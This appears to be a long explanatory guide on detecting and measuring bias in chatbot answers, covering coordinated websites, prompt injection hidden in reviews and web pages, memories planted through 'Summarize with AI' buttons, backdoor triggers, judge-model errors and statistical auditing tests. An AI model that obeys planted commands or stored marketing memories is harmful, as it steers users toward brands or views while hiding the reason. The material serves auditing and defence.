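The strongest evidence of coordination came from the websites. All 37 were set up on 15 September, and all but one were registered within eight minutes. The ten supposed news outlets at first shared the same description, including a leftover note about what they would publish "once a content-sourcing workflow exists". This points to a single operator but doesn't identify it, and a candidate who benefits from the skew didn't necessarily cause it. One candidate the sites promote said she was not behind them, and the campaign arm of the House Democrats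 also denied involvement.

Commercial promotion works in a similar way. Marketplace describes a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. A brand that doesn't exist has no reputation in the training data, so ordinary popularity cannot explain the recommendation. Germain also mentions a study he does not name, in which ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited, in about 44% of cases, a list where a company had ranked itself first, above its competitors.

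A citation gives an investigator somewhere to start, but it can mislead. Germain found that a chatbot's links sometimes lead to pages that don't contain the information in the answer. An assistant can also read a page without citing it, so a suspicious site may have influenced an answer that doesn't link to it.

In May 2026 Google changed the opening of its spam policies to list "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" among the techniques it counts as spam, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reports. Google described the change as a clarification of existing rules and said it may act against offending sites, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites work from Cornell Tech on why manipulation is hard to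 stop at the source. One difficulty is that a company's page ranking its own product first may be spam or ordinary marketing.

In October, none of the partisan network's sites appeared in Gemini, Google's AI Overviews or the first page of Google's ordinary search results. This could be because Google enforced its policy successfully or because its ranking had never favoured those sites, and the tests cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The policy does not apply to other companies' chatbots.

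### Instructions hidden in content

Germain's articles contained only false claims, but a page can also contain commands addressed to the assistant, which security researchers call prompt injection. Microsoft says documents, emails and web pages can all carry such commands. If a supplier's brochure contains a hidden command to recommend the supplier, an assistant asked to summarise the brochure may recommend the supplier even though nothing in the visible text supports it.

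Someone can plant the command on a page they don't own. Microsoft warns that trusted websites can carry such text in their comments, forums and user reviews. A sentence in a review of Brand C's drill could in principle steer an assistant towards Brand A, and the assistant's citation would lead to a respectable retailer's site.

False claims tend to reappear in the answer, where a reader can check them. A command is harder to spot there because it may change only the order of the brands, with no reason given. In the source, a command is easier to recognise than a false claim, because a concealed line telling AI assistants to put Brand A first has hardly any innocent explanation, while a glowing paragraph about Brand A could be an honest opinion.

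Microsoft says its assistants filter out known injection patterns and keep the user's instructions separate from outside content. These defences would do little against the hot-dog article, because it contained no instructions.

### Planted memories

A command can also include an instruction to remember something, so the skew continues after the conversation ends. The 50 promotional prompts that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons worked this way. Clicking a button sent the assistant both the command and a request for a summary. The 31 companies were all real businesses, from more than a dozen industries including health, finance and legal services, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts were written to store complete marketing copy, with product features and selling points.

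These numbers come from links in email traffic over 60 days, so they leave out buttons that people saw only on websites. Microsoft reports that it could no longer reproduce several of the earlier behaviours in Copilot, its own assistant. The report counts attempts, so it is good evidence that companies are trying this, helped by free tools that add the buttons to a website, but weak evidence about how well it works.

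A planted memory is easy to miss because it can skew an answer long after it was planted. Microsoft imagines a finance chief who clicks a summary button on a blog post and, weeks later, asks the assistant to compare cloud providers. By then the finance chief has forgotten the click, and the assistant strongly recommends the company behind the button.

Averages also hide planted memories. Suppose 1% of accounts contain a planted memory that raises the rate at which the model prefers Brand A by 50 percentage points. Across all users, the rate rises by half a point, or two answers in 400. A tester who uses new accounts will find no skew, while an affected user sees a large one and may be unable to convince anyone else that it exists.

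Unlike the tester, that user can usually check what the assistant has stored, because most assistants that store memories have a settings page where users can read and delete them. A company can also search its email and chat logs for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A match shows that a link reached someone at the company, but that person still has to check the memory settings to see whether the assistant stored anything. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. Given Grok's denial, the references seem more useful than the explanation, since a person can check them.

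### Disclosed instructions and paid placement

An operator may favour Brand A openly. A hardware chain, for example, can tell its assistant to recommend the brands it stocks and say so beside the chat window. It can also sell Brand A the top position and label the recommendation as an advertisement. An intruder could plant an identical instruction in the system prompt, and Brand A's preference rate would then be the same.

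The difference is who approved the text and whether users can find out about it. Approved text can still be hidden from users. xAI called the Grok change unauthorized because it had bypassed internal review. If managers had approved the same instruction, Grok could have given the same replies, and users would have known no more about the reason for them. An operator that secretly sells recommendations has authorized the skewed answers, but it is still deceiving its customers.

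Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who studies online influence campaigns, makes a similar distinction for political websites. She told NPR that pretending to be a news outlet crosses into deception, and that disclosing the funding would be the ethical thing to do. On this view, a campaign that writes pages for chatbots under its own name is advertising, even if its pages skew answers as much as deceptive ones do.

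Germain found that chatbots were drawing on sponsored content for certain kinds of financial advice. Even if the publisher and sponsor disclose the payment in a label on the original article, a chatbot's summary may leave the label out, and the user then receives what looks like independent advice.

A tester who finds that an assistant favours Brand A should therefore look for a commercial explanation before alleging manipulation. The product's terms, its help pages and the labels on its answers may mention a partnership. If they don't, an undisclosed deal is still possible, and the tester cannot distinguish it from an intrusion by the preference rate.

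### A skew that follows the context

Context manipulation predicts that the skew will vary with the text the model reads while the weights stay the same. For the shopping assistant:

1. On the same question, Brand A's preference rate is higher when the assistant has read the planted text than when it hasn't.
2. The rate can differ between two accounts, or between two products built on the same model, if only one of them carries the text.
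3. The rate can jump on a day when the developer has not changed the model.
4. The excess disappears once the text is gone from everything the model reads.

A skew from poisoned weights should instead appear in every account and every product that uses the model, unless other instructions suppress it. A later section explains how to find the cause by removing parts of the context one at a time.

A permanent system prompt is the most important exception for outsiders. If the operator's instruction to favour Brand A never changes, the skew will be steady for every user of that product, and an outsider who cannot remove the prompt may mistake the skew for a property of the weights. A new conversation loads the same prompt and the same stored memories, so a user has to switch memory off or use another account to rule out the memories.

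An assistant can also keep finding a planted claim after its source is removed, because other websites may have copied it, as happened with the hot-dog ranking. If a developer later trains a model on any of those pages, clearing the context may no longer remove the preference.

A backdoor can lead a tester to make the opposite mistake and blame the context for a fault in the weights. If the operator's system prompt happens to contain the trigger word for a bias towards Brand A, the skew will vanish when the tester removes the prompt, even though nobody manipulated it.

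Finally, ordinary context can produce all four results. If an assistant fetches mostly honest reviews that prefer Brand A, Brand A's lead will shrink when the tester turns off web search and may jump when a popular magazine publishes a new comparison. Even when someone has clearly published material to influence chatbots, as with the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites, researchers disagree about how much its appearance in answers is due to successful manipulation and how much to a shortage of better sources.

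## Measuring bias in a set of answers

An investigator can test for poisoned weights by comparing answers about different subjects, and for a manipulated context by comparing answers with and without a suspicious text. Both comparisons require scoring how favourable the answers are, and a poor scoring method can create a skew or hide one.

### Turning text into a number

The simplest method is to count choices:

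preference rate for Brand A = answers that recommend Brand A ÷ all answers

The tester needs to decide what counts as a recommendation before reading the answers. An answer can mention Brand A only to warn against it, and some answers recommend two brands. Counting only the top pick gives a different rate from counting every brand the assistant approves of. Either rule works if the tester also applies it to the reference.

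Counting is less useful when the answers are about politicians, because chatbots seldom pick one from a list. The tester can instead rate each answer for sentiment (how positive or negative the wording is) or stance (whether the text is for or against something). Sentiment and stance can differ. For example, "The ban ended years of misery" uses negative words to support a ban, so a sentiment detector might score it as hostile to the ban.

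Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, rated stance on a five-point scale: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral, mostly against and only against. Refusals had a category of their own. To compare models with voters, the researchers reduced the ratings to a single number:

net stance = share of answers in favour − share of answers against

The models scored between +0.91 and +0.95 on legalising same-sex marriage, and about −0.5 on the death penalty. A score near zero is harder to interpret, because a model that is always neutral gets the same score as one that supports an issue half the time and opposes it the other half.

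Matched questions, which differ only in the name of the party, person or brand, allow a closer comparison:

paired difference = average, over all questions, of (score of the answer about A − score of the answer about B)

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot for a profile, a joke and a list of weaknesses for each of two politicians, and scores the answers from −1 to +1. Politician A gets +0.6, +0.1 and −0.5, and Politician B gets +0.4, −0.1 and −0.7. The scores vary widely between requests, but A scores 0.2 higher on each one, so the paired difference is 0.2. This difference may be deserved, since an accurate chatbot will be harsher about B if B has a conviction for fraud. The tester should put the same questions to a reference model and check whether its paired difference is smaller.

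The tester can also show both answers to another language model, called a judge, and ask which is more favourable. A judge may detect that one speech is detailed and the other half-hearted, even if both would get the same stance rating. Its choice may also depend on which answer comes first, so the tester should present each pair in both orders.

### How the question changes the score

As the Craftsman example showed, a preference rate can depend heavily on the wording of the request. Röttger and colleagues collected 3,916 writing requests from real conversations with chatbots, spelling mistakes included, so that their political results wouldn't depend on a few phrasings. They replaced the subject of each request with a blank, then filled the blanks with 212 political issues, each framed three ways (for example, "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad"). This made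 about 2.49 million prompts. They tested eight models from late 2024 on a subset that used 1,000 of the requests.

The results for GPT-4o-mini show how strongly the framing affects the answers. Each number is a count of issues on which at least half of the answers got the same rating:

| Most common rating | Neutral framing | Positive framing | Negative framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only or mostly in favour | 67 | 167 | 0 |
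| Neutral | 69 | 6 | 0 |
| Only or mostly against | 44 | 1 | 197 |
| Refusal | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| No rating reached half | 32 | 33 | 15 |

A hostile answer posted without its question is weak evidence of bias, since the user may have asked for hostility. But the model's default stance still affected its answers when users asked for a slant. The more often GPT-4o-mini wrote purely favourable text about an issue by default, the less often it wrote purely critical text on request (a correlation of −0.65). A tester can therefore ask for both sides of an argument and compare how well the model makes each case.

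**Order of options.** Shopping agents favour certain positions on a page, and a model answering a multiple-choice question may favour certain letters. Shuffling the order for every question spreads this effect evenly across the options.

**Forced choice.** In 2023 and 2024, researchers often gave chatbots questionnaires such as the Political Compass Test, which places people on a political map according to the statements they agree with. Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that the stances models take on multiple-choice questions often differ from those they express in free answers. A contributor to *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that forced choices bring out a model's latent tendencies, whereas its ability to compensate for them matters more in realistic conversations. If so, a forced choice may be the more sensitive test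 for a planted preference, but it will overstate the bias users see. For example, a shopping assistant made to name one brand might otherwise have asked what the customer needed.

**Sampling temperature.** Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the assistant gives Brand A a probability of 40% and three rivals 20% each. The tester will measure a preference rate of about 40% at a temperature of 1, about 57% at 0.5, and 100% close to zero, where a modest lead will look like total favouritism. Users of a consumer app usually can't see or change the temperature, so a comparison between an app and a reference model can show a skew that comes only from a difference in temperature.

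**Language.** The tester should calculate the skew separately for each language, against a reference in that language. A model may have learned about a politician from different newspapers in each language, and a translated question can be more loaded than the original. The dialect experiment by Abbas and colleagues shows that an attacker can also make a bias depend on how people write. IssueBench covers only English, so its results may not carry over to other languages.

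**Refusals.** If 120 of the 400 shopping answers choose Brand A and 60 decline to choose, Brand A's preference rate is 30% of all answers but 35% of those that name a brand. In politics, the refusals may be the bias, such as when a chatbot will write jokes about one party but not the other. Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused on 24 of the 212 issues when Röttger and colleagues framed them positively, and on 4 when they framed them negatively. Much of that gap is probably harmless, since the issues include racism and domestic violence, which few people would want a chatbot to praise. Reporting refusals separately for each side lets readers judge whether a gap shows bias.

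### When the judge is wrong

With thousands of answers to rate, most testers use a judge model, and its mistakes can look like bias in the models it rates. Suppose two models are each hostile to a politician in 20% of their answers. The judge catches 90% of the hostile answers from both, but it also wrongly flags 10% of the first model's other answers and 20% of the second's, perhaps because the second model writes more bluntly. The judge would then label 26% of the first model's answers hostile and 34% of the second's, even though the two models are equally hostile.

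Of 100 answers from each model, 20 are hostile. For the first model, the judge correctly flags 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the other 80, so the measured rate is 26%. For the second, it also correctly flags 18 but wrongly flags 16, so the measured rate is 34%. The measured rates differ by 8 points even though the true rates are equal. Collecting more answers won't help, because the estimated difference will converge on 8 points, and a significance test (the subject of the next section) will find it statistically significant.

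The remedy is to have people read a sample of each model's answers and work out the judge's error rates for each model separately. The tester can then correct the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

This gives 16 ÷ 80 for the first model and 14 ÷ 70 for the second, both 20%. A single accuracy figure for the judge would not reveal the problem, because the judge in this example is correct on about 86% of all the answers, which seems good.

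A judge that makes the same errors on both models shrinks a real skew but doesn't create one. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless answers from each model, it would report a true gap of 10 points as 9.

To choose a judge, Röttger and colleagues had two researchers label 500 answers and tested 13 models against those labels. The best, Llama-3.1 70B, scored 0.77 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy that gives every category equal weight. Most of its errors came from confusing "only" with "mostly", and it almost never mistook support for opposition, so its ratings should be more reliable for the direction of a skew than for its exact size. It was also one of the models being tested for bias, so it rated its own answers.

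People can replace the judge, though they have leanings too. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors asked users how slanted they found chatbots' answers. Users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. Such ratings measure how an answer comes across, which matters for trust, but they don't measure whether it treats both sides equally.

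### How developers test their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic appears in five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, acted as the judge and scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looked for five faults:

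- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI reports that the worst scores for its older models are 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and that the GPT-5 models score about 30% lower. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero, so the scores are more useful for comparing versions than for measuring bias in absolute terms. The models answered charged liberal questions less objectively than charged conservative ones.

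OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics, so this is not the rate among political answers. If one answer in 100,000 concerned a particular candidate, and all of those answers were hostile, they would add only 0.001 percentage points to the overall rate.

Anthropic uses matched requests. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), six models answered 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as requests for essays defending opposite positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also one of the models under test, judged whether one answer in each pair was better or the two were similarly helpful. The even-handedness score is the share of pairs it considered similar:

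| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic warns that results can fluctuate between runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. Claude, Grok and Llama had their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, and Anthropic has found that a system prompt can noticeably change even-handedness. So the table ranks particular set-ups, and a low score doesn't show that the fault is in a model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two later models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, scored 95% and 96%.

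A second judge gave broadly similar results. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness for 92% of the answer pairs in a subsample, compared with 85% agreement among human raters in a similar exercise. But most pairs were even-handed, so two judges could often agree by chance. If each judge called 90% of pairs even-handed at random, they would agree on 82% of them. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes for the test, also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

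The two judges disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer only said the issue was complex and didn't do what the user asked. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. How biased Llama 4 appears therefore depends partly on whether a polite evasion counts as equal treatment.

These evaluations are poorly suited to finding tampering. Anthropic's score doesn't record which side got the better answer, so Llama 4's 66% could come from a skew toward one side or from unevenness in both directions. The score also averages over 150 topics, with nine pairs each. If poisoned data slanted every answer on one topic, the score would fall by at most 0.7 points, which is well within the differences between good models.

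Averages hid a similar difference in IssueBench. Averaged across all issues, the eight models' answers were nearly identical, but on China's political system, Qwen-2.5-72B, from a Chinese developer, usually wrote favourably while the others leaned negative. Scores for each subject are therefore more useful to an investigator than an overall score.

Outsiders can rerun Anthropic's test because the company has published the prompts and the judge's instructions. They can also use a different judge, or count which side wins each pair to find the direction of the bias. OpenAI's post gives only sample questions and a simplified version of the judge's instructions, which is not enough to repeat the test. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its estimate of bias in real traffic.

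OpenAI left web search out of its test, and Anthropic's test covers only single replies to short prompts. Neither test would detect a site like the Ballot Brief influencing answers through retrieval, or a preference planted in the memory an assistant stores about a user.

### Bias that a change of wording can miss

Answers to matched questions can show no difference even when a model depends heavily on the attribute being tested. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) compares such black-box tests with a method that changes the model's internal activity. It tests models with seven or eight billion parameters for racial and gender bias in simulated decisions.

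The researchers start with texts that signal the attribute, such as sentences in two dialects, and use them to find a corresponding direction in the model's internal activity. They remove any explicit mention of race or gender from the test question. While the model processes the question, they cancel any existing activity along that direction, then add back a chosen amount. They do this with 11 amounts, from strongly towards one group to strongly towards the other, and fit a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the model's sensitivity to the attribute.

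In one task, the model decided whether to convict a defendant based only on something the defendant had said. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, switching between African American and mainstream white dialect changed the conviction rate by 2.9 points. The white-box method gave a sensitivity of 19.7 points in the same direction. In a credit-scoring task, stating the applicant's gender changed Llama 3.1's rate of "bad credit" predictions by 0.7 points, while the white-box score was 5.1, with men rated as worse risks.

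The researchers checked the credit result without using the model's internals. They left out the stated gender and gave the applicants names that were almost exclusively male or female. The gap rose to 4.3 points, so the model's answers did depend on gender, and the original question had failed to reveal it. The white-box method did not show bias in every task. In simulated college admissions and medical diagnosis, both methods found little bias in most models.

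The bias measured in a black-box test can change direction with the wording of the prompt. When the researchers stated the speaker's race instead of implying it through dialect, Saul-7B convicted Black defendants 14.7 percentage points less often than white ones, the opposite of the dialect result. A tester who tried only one wording and assumed the result held for the other would have got the direction of the bias wrong.

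The white-box score is a slope, which is not on the same scale as a difference between two groups, so 19.7 against 2.9 does not mean that the bias is seven times as large as it looked. When Cyberey and colleagues derived the race direction from a different set of texts, Saul-7B's score fell to 4.6, a difference they attribute partly to where in the model they applied each direction. The method also assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction, which isn't true of every concept.

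An investigator with access to a model's weights could in principle look for a direction that represents Brand A and measure how much the recommendations depend on it. Strong dependence would show that the preference is in the weights, but Brand A's fame in the training data could produce that preference as easily as poisoned data could. The measurement could also reveal bias in a model trained by its developer to pass the usual tests. Cyberey and colleagues consider the possibility of such training a weakness of black-box auditing.

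### Auditing with fewer questions

Outside auditors often pay for each query and can send only a limited number. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer queries because it uses the answers so far to choose each new batch. The method is for auditing models that give numerical scores, for example for how toxic a comment is. It estimates how much better the model separates toxic comments from harmless ones about one social group than about another.

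After each batch, the auditor trains two small stand-in models that both reproduce the scores collected so far. One has the largest gap between the groups that is consistent with those scores, and the other has the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two values. The auditor next queries the comments on which the stand-ins disagree most, since those scores will narrow the range fastest, and stops when the range is narrow enough.

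The researchers compared this with random sampling that kept the groups in fixed proportions. They tested a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately biased, and GPT-4.1-mini guessing people's professions from biographies:

| Model under test | Permitted error in the gap | Queries with the new method | Queries with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
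| Hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The method reduces the number of queries most, by a factor of 41, for the detector with a large artificial bias at the stricter error limit. For the commercial model at the looser limit, it cuts the number of queries by less than a third.

The method also requires a pool of examples whose correct answers and social groups the auditor already knows. There is no known correct answer to which cordless drill is best, so the shopping tester cannot use the method as it stands. Choosing questions adaptively would also make a simple count misleading, because a tester who kept asking questions where Brand A's lead was most uncertain would no longer have a representative sample of what shoppers ask.

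## Testing whether a measured skew is more than chance

Suppose the shopping assistant recommended Brand A in 140 of its 400 answers. The tester asked a reference model the same 40 questions, 10 times each, and it recommended Brand A in 100 of its 400 answers. The preference rates are 35% and 25%, so the skew is 10 percentage points. Even two runs of the same model would rarely give identical rates, so a significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large.

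### The simple test

The test starts from the assumption that both models have the same underlying rate, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. The best estimate of that rate is 240 out of 800, or 30%. From it the tester can calculate the standard error, which is roughly the typical size of a chance gap:

standard error = √(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.032

Dividing the measured gap by the standard error gives the z-score:

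z = 0.10 ÷ 0.032 ≈ 3.1

If the null hypothesis were true, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up in about two tests out of a thousand, so the p-value is about 0.002. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The probability that the skew is due to chance also depends on how likely a real skew was before the test, so a p-value of 0.002 doesn't mean that this probability is 0.2%.

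The 800 answers are not independent, because they come from only 40 questions, but the calculation treats them like 800 separate coin tosses.

### Ten answers to the same question

A model might mention Brand A nine times out of ten when asked for a cheap drill, but never when asked for a quiet one. After the first few answers to either question, further answers reveal little about how often the model mentions Brand A across drill questions in general. A tester who happened to write several questions about cheap drills would get a high rate for Brand A, and repeating those questions would not correct it.

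The within-question correlation measures how much the answers to one question resemble each other. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if the model always gives the same answer to a given question. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, grows by this factor:

variance inflation = 1 + (answers per question − 1) × correlation

With a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The standard error grows by the square root of 3.7, from 3.2 points to 6.2. The z-score falls to about 1.6 and the p-value rises to about 0.11, so the same counts are no longer significant. Each model's 400 answers carry about as much information as 108 independent ones.

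Asking each of the 40 questions 100 times would hardly help. The tester would have 4,000 answers per model, but these would carry only about as much information as 130 independent answers, while asking 400 different questions once each would give 400 independent answers. Repeats help show which questions produce the skew, but a tester with a fixed budget will usually learn more from new questions.

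A p-value of 0.11 doesn't show that the assistant is even-handed, either. At the usual 95% confidence level, the data are compatible with skews from about −2 to +22 points. The test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, is only about 36% for a true 10-point skew. The tester would need about 1,200 answers per model, from 120 questions, to raise the power to the usual target of 80%.

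### Pairing by question

Because both models answered the same questions, the tester can make the comparison more precise without collecting more answers, by calculating the difference between the models' rates for each question and analysing those 40 differences. If a question about cheap drills leads both models to favour Brand A, it raises both rates, and the effect cancels out when the tester subtracts one from the other.

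Pairing helps more when the two models react similarly to the questions. If their underlying rates have a correlation of 0.8 across questions, the standard error drops to about 3.7 points, z is about 2.7 and p is about 0.007. If the rates are uncorrelated, pairing doesn't help and z stays at 1.6. The tester can tell which is the case from the spread of the 40 differences.

A permutation test gets a p-value from these differences without assuming that they follow a bell curve. If the two models behave alike, it makes no difference which of them the tester labels as the suspect. The test therefore goes as follows:

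1. Calculate the average of the 40 differences, which is 10 points.
2. For each question, toss a coin. On heads, swap the labels, so that the suspect's ten answers count as the reference's and the other way round.
3. Calculate the average again, and repeat the whole procedure 10,000 times.
4. Count how many of the shuffled averages are at least 10 points from zero in either direction. Their share is the p-value. (Testers usually add one to both counts, so that p is never exactly zero.)

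The result depends on what the tester shuffles. Swapping whole questions, as above, tests whether the skew would hold for other questions of the same kind. Shuffling individual answers within each question tests only whether the models differ on these 40 questions. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, shuffling within questions would give a z-score of about 3.6. The tester could then be very confident that the assistant favours Brand A on these 40 questions and somewhat less confident that it does so for shoppers in general. Shuffling all 800 answers together would repeat the mistake of the simple test.

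Showing that a skew is specific to one product requires testing the difference between that product's skew and another's. Suppose the skew is 10 points for drills (z = 2.7) and 5 points for saws (z = 1.35). Only the drill skew is significant, but the difference between the two is 5 points with a standard error of about 5.2, so its z-score is only about 1. The data therefore don't show that the skew differs between drills and saws.

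### Screening hundreds of brands

An investigator with no particular brand in mind might test 500 brands. At a threshold of 0.05, about 25 would look significant even if the assistant favoured none. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 500 brands the threshold becomes 0.0001, which requires a z-score of about 3.9, so even the 3.1 from the simple test would not be significant.

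The correction makes real skews harder to find. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, recommend collecting more answers to compensate, and give a formula for how many:

answers needed ∝ ((z for the threshold + z for the power) ÷ effect size)²

For 80% power, the second z is 0.84. Testing 500 brands instead of one raises the first z from 1.96 to 3.89, so the tester needs nearly three times as many answers to find a skew of the same size.

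Bonferroni keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. An investigator who wants a shortlist can accept a few false alarms and limit their proportion instead, which statisticians call controlling the false discovery rate. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the 500 p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank. If the investigator will accept an average of 10% false alarms in the shortlist, the threshold for the tenth-smallest p-value is 10 ÷ 500 × 0.10 = 0.002. A brand with a p-value of 0.002 would make the shortlist if at least nine others had smaller ones, although it would fail the Bonferroni test by a wide margin.

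A shortlist is a poor basis for accusing any one company on it. Before making an accusation, the investigator should retest the shortlisted brands with new questions, because any quirk in the wording of the original questions would produce the same result again. If only one brand is left to test, the threshold goes back to 0.05. The second result will also give a fairer estimate of the skew, because the brands that top a list of 500 are partly there by luck.

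The number of comparisons is easy to underestimate. The shopping tester noticed Brand A by reading the 400 answers, and would presumably have noticed Brand B, C or D if one of those had stood out, so the test effectively covered all four brands. When a user posts a suspicious set of answers online, the count should also include the comparisons made by every user who saw nothing odd and posted nothing. In both cases, testing the suspected skew on fresh questions avoids having to guess the number.

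### Comparing everything at once

A tester who suspects that a model may have changed, but doesn't know how and so doesn't know what to count, can compare all of its output with the reference model's. Researchers developed most tests of this kind to check whether companies that sell access to a model through an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model) serve the model they advertise.

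Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how similar pairs of answers to the same prompt are, and combine the averages into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average similarity of two suspect answers + average similarity of two reference answers − 2 × average similarity of a suspect answer and a reference answer

If the models are identical, all three averages are equal apart from chance, and the MMD is close to zero. If pairs from the same model are more alike than mixed pairs, the MMD is positive. The similarity measure that worked best counts the positions at which two answers have the same word or piece of a word. If two answers from the same model match in 12 positions on average and mixed pairs match in 10, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. The tester gets a p-value by shuffling answers between the two models, as before, or by repeatedly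 comparing the reference with itself.

In the main experiment, the models continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages. With an average of 10 answers per passage from each model, the test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarked or quantized versions of the models. Quantizing a model means storing its weights with less precision to save money. The test was much weaker against the mildest form of quantization. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through the new data, even when that data was code and the test used Wikipedia passages. The test could therefore help show that somebody has retrained a model, but harmless retraining would give the same result as poisoning.

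A rejection in such a test means the two models produce different text on at least one of these prompts. It doesn't identify the subject or the beneficiary, and the MMD doesn't show the direction of the difference. Suppose the suspect recommends Brand A 35% of the time on one question and the reference 25%. An MMD based only on whether an answer recommends Brand A would be the squared difference, 0.01, and would be the same if the rates were swapped.

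Another approach reduces each answer to a single number, such as its length or how positive its wording is, and compares how those numbers are distributed for two models. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the models in the share of answers that fall below any given value, so it can detect a change in the spread of sentiment even if the average stays the same. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, applied it to reviews, news stories and tweets written by older OpenAI models. They mixed text from two models in different proportions and tested whether they could tell the mixtures apart. With 11,000 texts in each mixture, comparing word counts detected a 3-percentage-point difference in the proportions 97% of the time, but never a 2-point difference. With 22,000 texts, it detected a 2-point difference 84% of the time, but never a 1-point difference.

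Another experiment tested context manipulation. Llama 3 wrote 3,000 fictional book reviews with its normal system prompt and 3,000 more with an added line that described it as the "darkest and saddest LLM ever", which the prompt also told it to ignore. The reviews looked ordinary to a reader, but average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42, far more than chance would explain. A line describing the model as the brightest and happiest also lowered the average, to 0.48. The test correctly showed that something had changed, but inferring the hidden instruction from the direction of the change would have given the opposite of the real instruction in the second case.

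Testing a dozen text features, like testing a dozen brands, makes it more likely that at least one will look skewed by chance. Dima and colleagues tried the Bonferroni correction and Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of independent tests into one. For example, three independent p-values of 0.08, each unconvincing alone, combine to about 0.02. With either method, they could reliably detect a 3-point difference in the larger mixtures, so the tester doesn't have to know in advance which feature will change.

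A third kind of test checks whether the suspect model's answers are typical of the reference model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes one. For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the suspect model and 100 from the reference model. The tester scores each answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely next words its words appear, then finds where the suspect model's answer ranks among the 100. If the models are the same, that answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so over 100 prompts the ranks should be spread evenly. If they bunch together instead, that is evidence that the models differ.

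Zhu and colleagues measured power while varying the share of answers that came from an altered model, then averaged it over the full range from none to all. When the alteration was a hidden system prompt telling the model to abandon its safety rules, average power was between 0.86 and 0.90. For lightly quantized models, it was mostly around 0.05, hardly better than no test at all. A system prompt that mentioned only drills would probably be just as hard to detect with general questions, because it would leave nearly all the answers unchanged.

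Unlike the other tests, this one needs only one ordinary-looking question at a time, so a dishonest company can't easily recognise the audit and switch to the genuine model. But the tester must run the reference model on their own computers, which rules out models whose developers keep the weights private.

The method of Rauba and colleagues compares the meaning of answers rather than their wording. The tester chooses how many answers to collect and gathers that many both before and after a change, such as a new instruction in the prompt. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scores how close pairs of answers are. A permutation test compares the scores for pairs within the original set with those for pairs across the two sets. The test shuffles the answers rather than the scores because one unusual answer affects every score that includes it.

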